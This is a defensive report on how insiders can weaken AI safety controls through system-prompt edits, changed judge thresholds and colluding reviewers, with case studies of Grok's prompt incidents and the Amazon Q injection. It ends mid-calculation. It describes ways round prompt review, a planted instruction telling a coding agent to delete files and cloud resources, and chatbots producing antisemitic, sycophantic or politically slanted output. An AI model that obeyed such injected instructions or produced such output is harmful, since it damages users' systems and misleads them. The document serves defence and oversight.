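# Insider threats to AI safety controls: prompt changes, altered judging criteria and colluding reviewers

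## Who the insiders are and which safety controls they can reach

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access to an organisation uses that access to harm it. At companies that offer AI systems to the public, the things an insider can harm include the safety controls around the model. An employee or contractor can edit the written instructions the model runs under, change what an automated check on its outputs counts as a violation, or, if they review doubtful cases, approve outputs that should have stayed blocked. All three leave the model itself exactly as its developers trained and tested it.

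### The people

An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses access that the organisation legitimately gave them. Official definitions tend to be wider. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, includes anyone who has or once had authorised access or inside knowledge, even loyal staff. It defines the threat as the harm such a person might do, on purpose or not. Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) also covers unintentional harm. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) limits the term to those who betray trust, which is closer to everyday use. It then applies the term to AI models that act against the organisation running them, as does *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026). That is a different problem, because the prompt changes, altered judging criteria and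 colluding reviewers covered here all require a person.

Martin and Mercer sort human insiders along several scales. The two most relevant here are how deliberate the act is and how much an outsider directs it. Malicious insiders act deliberately and for private reasons, such as a grievance, a belief or money. Most known malicious insiders became active only after joining, and deliberate infiltration is rarer. Background checks at hiring therefore miss much of the problem, because an engineer who damages a control in her fourth year may have had no intention of doing so when she was hired.

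Other insiders act for someone else. Criminals bribed overseas support agents of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to steal customer data. SecurityInfoWatch's *Why CISA’s New Insider Threat Guidance Is a Call to Action* puts the cost of the breach at $400 million. The agents were low-ranking but had access because their daily work required it, as do the people who review flagged AI outputs. Outsiders can also coerce people in these positions who would not help willingly. CISA classifies insiders who work with outsiders as "collusive threats". Collusion in a narrower sense, a secret agreement between people whose roles are meant to check each other, is more dangerous to a review process because it can defeat a requirement for a second signature.

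CISA divides careless insiders into negligent ones, who know a rule and ignore it, and accidental ones, who make a mistake. For example, an engineer might negligently skip the review of a prompt edit because it looks trivial, or accidentally paste a test version into the live system, and users would get the same altered assistant in either case.

An insider who weakens a control on a superior's orders is the hardest to classify. He may hide nothing and may believe the order is all the permission he needs. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that senior leaders often have the authority to override security controls, can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence internal review. They worry about an executive who has a model trained to serve him secretly, and they cite Volkswagen's emissions fraud as a precedent for power without accountability. The same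 argument applies to smaller changes. Whether the subordinate misused his access depends on whether the superior was entitled to order the change, and a company can't determine that if it has never written down who may loosen a safety control.

Records rarely show motive. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity-management company SailPoint, said in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account. An audit log, a record of who did what and when that those people cannot alter, will show that an account changed a line at 14:02, but not why. A control that works only against bad intentions is therefore weak, which is one reason to divide authority over each change.

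### One request, from prompt to user

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a general chat assistant how to alter a doctor's prescription to get a larger dose from a pharmacy.

The system prompt contains the written instructions that the operator, the company running the assistant, gives the model before anything the user types. It sets the assistant's role and tone, and often names the kinds of request it should refuse. It is ordinary text that product engineers, prompt writers and on-call staff can typically edit in a configuration store or a code repository. If the servers read it from a live configuration, an edit can affect every new conversation within seconds or minutes. If it ships with the software, the edit takes effect with the next release, perhaps hours or days later. xAI traced misbehaviour by its chatbot Grok in 2025 to system prompt edits.

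The model then writes a reply using its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Normally, only a small group of training staff can change the weights. Further training on a small set of examples can finish in minutes or hours, while a large training run takes weeks or months. The new version then usually has to clear a release gate, a set of tests that a model or change must pass before it goes into use. Switching traffic to another existing version is quicker, and whoever manages deployment can do it.

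The next control is the automated judge, a model or classifier that scores outputs against written criteria. If it gives the reply about the prescription 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the operator blocks everything above 0.7 (both numbers are invented), the user never sees the reply. That outcome depends on the judging criteria, which are the policy text, the scoring guide, the cut-off and the test cases that decide what counts as a violation. Policy staff usually write the text, engineers set the cut-off, and contractors may label the test cases. If someone raises the cut-off to 0.9, the next reply that scores 0.8 reaches the user. An edit to the policy text takes effect just as quickly if the judge is a language model that reads the text each time, but a classifier that learned the policy in training changes only when someone retrains it.

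A flagged reply goes into the review queue, the list of flagged outputs or accounts waiting for a human decision. Reviewers, many of whom work for outside firms, decide the items assigned to them, and their decisions take effect immediately. A team lead who rewrites the reviewers' instructions affects far more items than any one reviewer can. Some operators hold the output until a reviewer has decided. Few users would tolerate that wait in a live chat, so the operator may block the reply immediately and have the reviewer decide later whether the account can stay active.

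Users see a reply or a refusal, but they cannot see which system prompt or cut-off was in force. They can complain about a bad answer, and complaints are sometimes the first sign of trouble.

Speed matters because insider incidents can take months to contain. CISA's revised guide to insider threats, published in September 2026, cites research which found that organisations took 81 days on average to contain an insider incident, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). That average covers incidents of every kind, so it isn't an estimate for AI controls specifically. But if a prompt edit went live in a minute and took that long to contain, it would shape every conversation for nearly three months.

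### Integrity, and the limits of guarding the weights

Information security traditionally has three goals: keeping information from people who should not have it (confidentiality), keeping systems running (availability), and keeping data and systems authentic and free of unauthorised changes (integrity). Banerjee and Aarne define integrity for AI as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. They consider integrity the neglected goal. Companies protect availability without prompting because outages cost revenue. Confidentiality has a framework in the research organisation RAND's report on securing model weights, though companies have yet to implement it fully. Integrity has no comparable framework.

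Weights deserve this attention because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere, without the operator's controls. Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) guidance recommends limiting access to the weights to a few privileged users and requiring two people to act together. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* names two things a malicious insider might do with a company's internal model: hand its weights to a foreign government or remove its safety filters. Handing over the weights breaches secrecy, while removing the filters breaches integrity, and a defence against one can be useless against the other.

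Suppose a company encrypts its model's weights, requires two people to be present to unlock them, and uses a checksum, a short code computed from the file, to confirm that the running copy matches the approved one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend such checksums against an attacker who swaps in a different model. Now an engineer deletes the line about prescription drugs from the system prompt. The two-person rule doesn't stop her, because she didn't open the weights, and the checksum still matches. Yet the assistant may answer a question today that it refused yesterday. A raised cut-off or a wrongly approved output would pass the same checks, since neither alters the weights. These actions can compromise integrity without breaching secrecy. An operator that publishes its system prompt does the reverse, giving up secrecy without losing integrity.

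The literature has so far barely covered these controls. The general definition in *AI Integrity* plainly covers an unauthorised prompt edit, but Banerjee and Aarne list weights, training data and the infrastructure for training and running models as what needs protecting, and their analysis of attacks is mostly about poisoned training data. Press accounts of CISA's revised guide disagree about its section on AI. According to Security Today, it covers insiders who poison training data, alter model parameters or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine and SecureWorld describe a narrower section about the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. None of the three accounts mentions system prompts, judging criteria or review queues.

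Public cases also involve theft more often than sabotage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors in models, discusses alleged thefts from Tesla, Google and Yahoo, and one alleged sabotage at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok.

ByteDance dismissed an intern in August 2024 who, according to a company statement quoted by Futurism, had "maliciously interfered" with model training in a research project of its commercial technology team. Chen reports in *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* that this team handles advertising technology. Reese and colleagues cite a press report of manipulated code and unauthorised modifications. The scale of the damage is disputed. The headline of Rogelberg's (2024) article, *The company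 that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, gives a figure of $10 million. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance called online claims of 8,000 affected processors and losses in the millions exaggerated. It also denied any effect on its online business or its large models.

This case falls outside the three routes because the sabotage happened during training, before there was a finished model to instruct, judge or review. Most of the firm details come from the employer, ByteDance, which had an interest in making the damage look small. Still, the company's own account shows that a very junior person with ordinary working access could deliberately disrupt an AI project.

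### A simple model of three controls

How much harm gets through when one control weakens depends on the others. Let *p* be the share of harmful requests for which the model produces the harmful output, *m* the share of those outputs that the judge misses, and *a* the share of flagged ones that a reviewer wrongly approves. A harmful output reaches the user if the judge misses it, or if the judge catches it and the reviewer lets it go. The share of harmful requests that end in a delivered harmful output is therefore

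*p* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *a*]

The table applies this to 100,000 harmful requests. All values are invented. The first row uses *p* = 2%, *m* = 5% and *a* = 10%, and each later row raises one of them tenfold.

| Case | Harmful outputs produced | Missed by the judge | Flagged | Wrongly approved | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 190 | 290 |
| *p* raised to 20% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 19,000 | 1,900 | 2,900 |
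| *m* raised to 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| *a* raised to 100% | 2,000 | 100 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

An edited system prompt acts mainly on *p*, altered judging criteria on *m* and a compromised reviewer on *a*. The same tenfold increase has unequal effects because *p* multiplies the rest of the formula, whereas the judge and the reviewers partly compensate for each other's failures. Even if both failed completely, they could let through no more than the 2,000 outputs the model produced. The ranking depends on the design. If the operator blocks every flagged reply automatically, *a* is zero, the formula becomes *p* × *m*, and a tenfold rise in *m* is as bad as a tenfold rise in *p*.

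Each change also affects the queue differently. Flagged items rise from 1,900 to 19,000 when *p* goes up and fall to 1,000 when the judge becomes lax. When a reviewer approves everything, the number of flags stays at 1,900, but rejections drop from 1,710 to zero. A real queue is harder to interpret because it also holds harmless outputs that the judge flagged by mistake, and the number of harmful requests changes from day to day.

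The model assumes that errors are independent, so a change in one rate leaves the other two unchanged, and an output that the judge misses is no more likely than any other to get past a person. Real controls often share parts. If reviewers work from the same policy text as the judge, one edit to that text can raise *m* and *a* together. With both at 50% (again an invented figure), 1,500 harmful outputs are delivered. A changed system prompt may also produce kinds of harmful output that nobody tested the judge on, raising both *p* and *m*. With *p* at 20% and *m* at 50%, 11,000 of the 100,000 requests succeed, almost four times as many as when only *p* rises.

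## How a prompt change reaches users and what it can do

An insider's edit to the system prompt reaches users by the same path as the honest edits product teams routinely make. It can raise *p*, the rate at which harmful requests produce harmful outputs. It can also do damage that the formula for the three controls leaves out, such as making the assistant push a political view or suppress a fact in response to harmless questions.

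### From the edit to live traffic

Developers usually keep prompts close to the software that uses them. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes prompts stored in variables, functions or configuration settings, often with blanks that the program fills in for each request. Operators can also keep prompts in a configuration service, a store of settings that running servers check regularly. A feature flag turns a passage of the prompt on or off, for everyone or for some users. A per-product override replaces or extends the shared prompt in a single product.

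| Where the text sits | How an edit reaches users | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Someone merges the edit, and it ships with the next software release | Old and new wording, author, time and any recorded approval |
| Configuration service | Running servers pick up the new wording within seconds or minutes | The service's change history, if the operator keeps one |
| Feature flag | Someone flips a switch, and a passage enters or leaves the prompt | The flag's history, while the text file stays the same |
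| Per-product override | One product gets different wording and the others keep the shared prompt | A change in that product's files or settings only |

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publishes prompt templates for its Grok chat assistant and for the @grok bot, which replies to people who mention it in posts on the social network X. A Chinese repost of those templates, Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), includes switches named "disable_search" and "enable_memory", which control whether the prompt includes passages about web search and remembering past conversations. A server assembles the prompt from a template, the current switches and the text for that product, so the complete prompt may not exist in any one file. Someone who reviews a one-line edit may therefore not see the whole prompt it ends up in.

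In a careful process, one person writes the edit, a second reviews it, tests run on the assembled prompt, and the new wording goes to a small share of users before everyone else. In a loose process, the person who writes the edit can also publish it. Either process may keep a complete record of the wording but record almost none of the reasons for changing it. Tafreshipour and colleagues traced 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects up to August 2024 and found that developers mentioned only 21.9% of them in the commit message, the short note accompanying a code change. Some of those messages were as vague as "Update prompts". Large AI companies may keep better notes than volunteer projects do. If they don't, an investigator looking for an illegitimate edit has to search through many unexplained ones.

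A system prompt can contain many edits to search through. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites Drew Breunig's review of the 17,000-word system prompt for Anthropic's assistant Claude. He found many "hotfixes", snippets that staff had apparently added to patch problems after release. One stated that Trump was president, which Claude's training data couldn't have shown.

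### Why a few words are enough

A language model writes its reply in small pieces, each a word or part of a word. For every piece, it calculates how likely each possible continuation is, given all the text so far. The probability of a reply *y* can be written as

*P*(*y* | *s*, *x*; *θ*)

where *s* is the system prompt, *x* is the conversation with the user and *θ* is the weights. Training changes *θ* and produces a new version of the model. A prompt edit changes only *s*, which is the same for every user's *x*, so it can shift the probabilities in every conversation while the model's version number stays the same.

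Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI also told Fortune that a new system prompt can change behaviour quickly without a full update (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). More controlled methods take more work. Platformer contrasts prompt editing with Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which Anthropic made its model obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge by finding the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplifying them. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's output very fast, with no regard for side effects, would edit its prompt.

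A change this fast can reach users without being tested. If a company's release gate runs only when there is a new model version, a prompt edit never triggers it. Even a nightly test can miss the edit if it loads the wrong prompt. Suppose a company offers the same model in a chat app and as a bot on a social network, and its nightly tests use the chat app's prompt. If someone edits the bot's prompt, the tests still pass because the chat app hasn't changed, but the bot's users get the altered behaviour. A test through the API, the interface that lets other companies' software call the model, might load no product prompt at all.

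### February 2025: the instruction to ignore critical sources

Days after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, users found an instruction telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could see it because a setting displayed the model's chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before answering. The instruction didn't fully work. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, describes an exchange in which Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for biggest spreader of disinformation on X.

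Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder and its head of engineering, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he said an employee had made it because they believed it would help, without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that xAI reversed the edit as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. He also argued that the episode showed the system was working, since users could read the prompt.

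Outsiders could confirm that the instruction existed, but Babuschkin's word is the only evidence for the employee's role, the motive and Musk's non-involvement. His account also leaves unclear which control failed. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), reviewers reportedly missed the change before a larger update went live. That would mean a review took place and failed, whereas if the employee published the edit alone, there was no effective review. The Decoder also notes that the prompt Babuschkin praised for its openness contained an instruction never to display it, which he said was meant to keep the text from appearing in answers by accident.

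If Babuschkin's account is right, the employee was at worst a negligent insider in CISA's sense, and only if xAI had a rule requiring approval. xAI itself was using prompt edits for quick fixes that same week. After Grok named Trump when asked who deserved the death penalty, staff added an instruction that stopped it from commenting on the subject.

After xAI reversed the edit, it was still unclear what controlled Grok's answers. When The Decoder repeated the question about misinformation in April, both Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk and Trump and gave a cautious non-answer. xAI said the prompt hadn't changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment to the output, neither of which would be visible to someone who checked only the prompt.

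### May 2025: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

On 14 May 2025, the @grok bot began answering unrelated questions with commentary on an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. People had asked about HBO Max's name change, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about attacks on white farmers. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

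xAI explained itself late on Thursday, nearly two days after the edit by the count of Newsday (2025), which carried the Associated Press report. The full statement appears in VentureBeat. According to xAI, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which violated company policy, and whoever made it had circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

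The behaviour is well established. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that users saved screenshots and CNBC reproduced the replies. Golbeck's reasoning also supports the claim that someone had given the bot an instruction. She said chatbot answers normally vary from one attempt to the next, but these kept returning to nearly identical points whatever the user asked. She thought someone had tried to set the answer to a particular question in advance and had made a mistake that caused it to come up far too often.

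xAI's own account is the only source for almost everything else. The company didn't publish the altered wording. The only version in circulation is one Grok produced when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked for it, and chatbots often make up such text. xAI also didn't explain how the edit got past review or say what happened to the staff involved. Its statement didn't say who made the edit, or even whether that person was an employee. But xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which strongly implies that an employee was responsible, and Newsday reported this as fact. Grok told users that a "rogue employee" had done it, but a chatbot has no way to verify that.

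Many observers suspected Musk, who had often made similar claims about South Africa and repeated several after the incident. That is a reason to ask who ordered the edit, but none of these accounts contains evidence that Musk did. VentureBeat considered a political stunt, a disgruntled employee and a failed experiment all possible explanations. The case is good evidence that one edit could bypass a review process and reach the public within hours, but the motive remains unclear.

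The prompt change may also have affected answers on subjects other than South Africa. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that a general instruction to distrust "mainstream narratives" could have caused both the Holocaust answer and the South Africa replies. The explanation is plausible, but it relies partly on prompt text that Grok supplied, and the South Africa replies had largely stopped by 15 May.

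### July 2025: a harmful change that xAI made itself

On 8 July 2025, xAI's @grok bot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that xAI never called unauthorised. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation. xAI said that at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot unexpectedly put instructions that were no longer meant for use back into the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

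Staff then removed and tested passages to find the ones responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI said that in a thread full of hate speech, those lines led Grok to reinforce the hatred and override its other values.

In its statement, xAI described an update that had an unintended effect. It didn't blame an employee or mention a circumvented review. On that account, this was an authorised change that went wrong and not an insider case, although xAI didn't say who approved the update or what the reviewers saw. The May change was unauthorised, but in both cases users received harmful output within hours of a change to the bot's instructions.

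Outsiders had trouble checking this account too. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison writes that he looked for the "politically correct" line in the prompts xAI had been publishing since May and couldn't find it anywhere in their history. xAI was updating that public collection by hand, so it could differ from the prompt actually running.

An openly acknowledged change at about the same time told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez dates the change to Monday 7 July. Some press accounts blame these new instructions for the antisemitic posts, whereas xAI blamed the deprecated ones. Musk offered a third explanation on 12 July, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025). He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's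 political extremes with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model, the underlying model before any product instructions. All three explanations can be partly true, since the same instruction can have different effects on different models.

xAI kept using the prompt for repairs. When users noticed that the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering, the company added a line requiring "independent analysis" in place of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, according to The Decoder (2025).

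### How far honest edits move behaviour

The New York Times measured some of these effects by running 41 political questions through Grok's API with the system prompts that xAI had used at various dates. The questions came from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. FlowingData (2025) reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, mostly on the government and the economy, and the answers to about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The leftward shifts were the opposite of what Musk's public complaints about a "woke" Grok suggest he wanted.

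One of the reporters' questions was which side of American politics had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics. With the July prompt that called for politically incorrect answers, it said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. The reporters also tried a version for businesses that runs without these instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Test results for one product therefore can't be assumed to hold for another. The sample is small, and a replay through the API may not reproduce everything that users on X received.

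*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a prompt edit with no political purpose. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, because the new model was wordy. The instruction asked for at most 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, Anthropic ran broader tests, deleting lines from the prompt to see the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

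The three per cent figure comes from one evaluation of coding ability and doesn't describe everything that users noticed. Complaints had begun in early March, before this edit, and Anthropic traced them to two other changes as well, a lower default for how long the model reasons and a bug that discarded its earlier reasoning. Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which InfoQ (2026) summarises, found a shift from researching first to editing first. The audit covered the product as a whole and doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt line.

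How the tests failed is more useful to a defender than the 3% figure. Anthropic was honestly looking for harm and had weeks to do it, but still missed it because its evaluations were too narrow. Many of its staff were also using different builds from the public one. The API wasn't affected, so a customer who tested the model there would have found nothing wrong. A malicious edit aimed at one topic could be even harder to detect in a test of general quality, because most answers would stay the same.

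OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o in April 2025, when ChatGPT started to flatter users and agree with almost anything. OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin said the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects and had released a first fix overnight (quoted in Willison, 2025, *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*). The old prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preferences. But the prompt was only part of the cause. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes the behaviour to a GPT-4o update that the company released on 25 April and began to roll back on 28 April. It gives no separate figure for the prompt's effect.

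Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of a prompt's wording, which ranges from negligible to very large. *History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) found that one added sentence raised the rate of unsafe choices in several leading models from under 4% to between 91% and 98%, but only when the record of earlier actions already showed unsafe behavior. A reviewer who tested the sentence on a record without unsafe actions would have seen little wrong.

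The effect of a prompt change also depends on the kind of instruction. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) reports tests on 17 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights). Instructions about persona and format changed the models' internal processing deeply, while safety instructions barely changed it. Deeper changes also predicted larger changes in behaviour, with a correlation of 0.76. If that holds for commercial assistants, deleting the line about prescription drugs in the earlier example might do less than expected, because the model's training would still lead it to refuse, while adding a line about tone might do more.

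The July 2025 incident fits this pattern. The lines that xAI blamed were about personality and style, and none mentioned Jews, Hitler or safety. A review process that closely checks only edits to safety rules would have let them through. The largest commercial models may respond differently from the ones in the study, so an operator would have to test its own.

### Amazon Q: the same path without an insider

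In July 2025, an outsider used the release process of Amazon Q Developer to send a destructive prompt to its users. Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, that works as an extension inside a popular code editor. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt contained instructions to delete local files and cloud resources, including stored data, servers and user accounts, and presented this as a cleaning task. An assistant that can run commands can act on a bad instruction, so the possible harm was much greater than that of an offensive reply.

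AWS confirmed the main facts in its *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). Its automated build system used a GitHub token, a credential for the site where it kept the extension's code, with broader permissions than it should have had. The outsider gained access to the token and committed the malicious code to the public repository. The release process then automatically included the code in version 1.84.0. Johnivan (2025) reports in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* that, according to public logs, the code was submitted on 13 July. CyberInsider (2025) reports that the attacker claimed to be exposing "AI security theater".

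AWS found that a syntax error had kept the code from running, so the code changed nothing in customers' systems. The error, rather than any review or test, prevented harm. Johnivan mentions speculation that a working version could have put a million developers at risk. AWS mentions no involvement by its staff, but an employee with permission to commit code wouldn't have needed the token, and the same automatic release would have delivered the edit to users.

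AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0 without the malicious code. It also had to ask customers to update, because the code remained on every computer that still had the old version. By contrast, when a prompt is stored on the operator's own servers, as Grok's is, the operator can restore the old wording for everyone at once.

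## Preventing and detecting unauthorised prompt changes

A controlled release is meant to block an unauthorised prompt edit before it goes live, and to raise an alarm quickly if the edit gets through. It has to work whatever the editor's motive.

Two models for protecting ordinary software deal with code and settings in general, and most of their rules apply directly to a system prompt. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification for protecting software on its way from author to user, and SLSA's *Source* grades how well an organisation controls changes to its code. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* (BAB) describes a check that decides whether a program may start on Borg, the system that runs Google's services. Google says it put key ideas from BAB into SLSA, so the two are not independent endorsements of the same approach.

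### The proposed edit, the tests and the second approval

In a controlled release, the engineer who wants to delete the line about prescription drugs can't edit the live prompt directly. She proposes the deletion in a version control system, which keeps every earlier version of the files. How well this protects the prompt depends on which of the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) the release process meets.

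| SLSA source level | Main requirement | What it adds for a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version control | Every version of the wording has a fixed identifier |
| 2 | Permanent history, with a record of how each version came about | An investigator can see who changed the wording, when, and which controls were on |
| 3 | Technical enforcement of the organisation's own rules | Nobody can merge an edit that skipped a required test |
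| 4 | Agreement of two trusted people to every change | Nobody can change the wording alone |

The first two levels prevent untraceable edits, but they only record who made a harmful edit and do not block it. The history is not fully permanent, because SLSA allows an organisation to remove material for legal or privacy reasons. SLSA recommends that an administrator and a second trusted person do this together.

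Automated tests then run on the edited prompt. They catch accidents, such as a broken template, and any harm that somebody thought to test for. The deletion may fail these tests if they include a question about how to alter a prescription. Otherwise it passes, as Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of testing.

Next, someone other than the author has to approve the edit. SLSA requires the approval to cover the final version, so if the author changes a word after the review, the reviewer has to look again. Each approval also applies to only one context, so wording that a reviewer accepted for a coding tool would need a new review before it went into a public chatbot. SLSA also requires that the reviewer clearly see the result of accepting the change. For a prompt that a server assembles from templates and switches, this means showing the whole assembled text.

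The second approval stops an insider who acts alone but not two who collude, and it does little if the reviewer approves without reading the change. SLSA's rules leave two further gaps. An organisation can exempt a "trusted robot", an automated account that may merge changes without two reviewers, provided no one person can influence its identity or code. Administrators can also change the security policy. If someone switches a control off and on again, SLSA counts its protection only from the restart, so the lapse stays visible in the record.

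### A signed record of the approved text

Once the edit is approved, the release system calculates a hash, a short code derived from the text, so that it can recognise exactly that text later. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. The checksum that protects model weights works on the same principle.

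A hash can show that two texts are identical, but not that anyone approved them. The system therefore adds a digital signature to show approval. A private key produces the signature, and the matching public key checks it (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025, *How Google Does It*). Any server can hold the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes the check.

The signed record should contain the prompt's hash, the product, the version number, the author, the approver and the test results. The hash will no longer match if someone changes the prompt after approval, and the signature will fail if someone edits the record to invent an approver. The version number guards against the return of an old prompt whose signature is still valid. Something similar happened to Grok in July 2025, when instructions that xAI had retired came back into use.

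A signature doesn't show that a prompt's wording is good, and whoever controls the private key can approve anything. An automated release system should therefore hold the key and sign only when the approvals and test results are in place. Lees and Chuvakin also advise companies with several projects to keep the deployment policy, the signing authorities and the signed approvals in separate projects, so that access to one doesn't give access to all.

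### Servers that refuse unsigned text

xAI already had a review process for prompt changes in May 2025, and somebody got around it. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes the same weakness in ordinary software: an insider can bypass the usual release process and deploy untrusted code, by accident or on purpose. The check has to be at the point where new text enters service.

On Borg, the central controller checks each program with BAB before starting it. BAB compares the program with a policy the service's owners wrote. By default, the policy requires that the code come from the company's repository and that settings, including command-line flags, go through the same review as code. If the program doesn't comply with the policy, the controller doesn't start it or issue the cryptographic credential it would need to prove its identity to other services, even if the employee has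 permission to deploy. Changing the policy is a code change, so it also needs review.

BAB blocks programs when they start, but a chat server may run for weeks and fetch new wording from a configuration service every minute. To protect prompts, the server would have to check the signature each time it loads one, and keep the last valid version if the check fails. Our engineer could then no longer publish her deletion directly.

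Google lets some services opt out of blocking by Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) if they give a justification. Developers can also override the blocking in an emergency, and BAB logs these overrides. More important for AI, how strict BAB is depends mainly on whether a service can access sensitive data. A service without such access may have a looser policy, or none. A company that copied this rule could easily apply a lenient policy to system prompts, because a prompt contains no customer data, although it shapes every answer customers get. Google's account dates from May 2024 and gives no count of the unauthorised changes BAB has stopped.

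### Comparing the live prompt with the approved one

A monitor can catch changes that the earlier steps missed by hashing the prompt that the servers are actually using and comparing the result with the signed record. BAB similarly checks at least once a day whether running programs still comply with their policies. A day is too long for a public chatbot. Grok's off-topic replies in May 2025 stopped within hours, so a daily check might have run before the edit and again after the repair, and missed the change. Hashing a few thousand words takes a tiny fraction of a second, so checking every minute is practical.

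The monitor has to check the text as the model receives it, because a hash of the file in the repository would miss an override in one product or a switch that removes a passage. But this text contains parts that legitimately differ between conversations, such as the date or the user's saved preferences. The operator can leave these parts out of the hash and keep a separate list of what may go into them. The hash comparison then won't detect anything inserted there, so the list itself needs review.

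BAB's daily check notifies the owners of the service, which works for mistakes but is weak if the person responsible belongs to that team. Google also notifies its central security team of emergency deployments, and a mismatch in a live prompt should be reported the same way. A matching hash proves only that the prompt's wording is what was approved. It can't reveal a harmful edit that two people approved, or a change to the weights or to an output filter.

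### How many test requests it takes

Behavioural tests cover some of that gap because they check the system's answers. The operator sends a fixed set of requests to the live system at regular intervals, by the same route as users' messages, and counts the wrong answers. Some wrong answers are normal, so the operator has to decide how many are too many.

Suppose the assistant normally refuses 99% of the harmful requests in the set, and the operator wants to notice if that falls to 97%. All the rates in this example are invented. If each answer is wrong with probability *q*, independently of the others, the number of wrong answers *X* among *n* requests follows the binomial distribution:

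*P*(*X* = *k*) = C(*n*, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* requests out of *n*. The fall to 97% means that *q* rises from 1% to 3%. The operator will accept a false alarm in at most 1% of runs, and wants the chance that one run detects the fall (the power) to be at least 90%.

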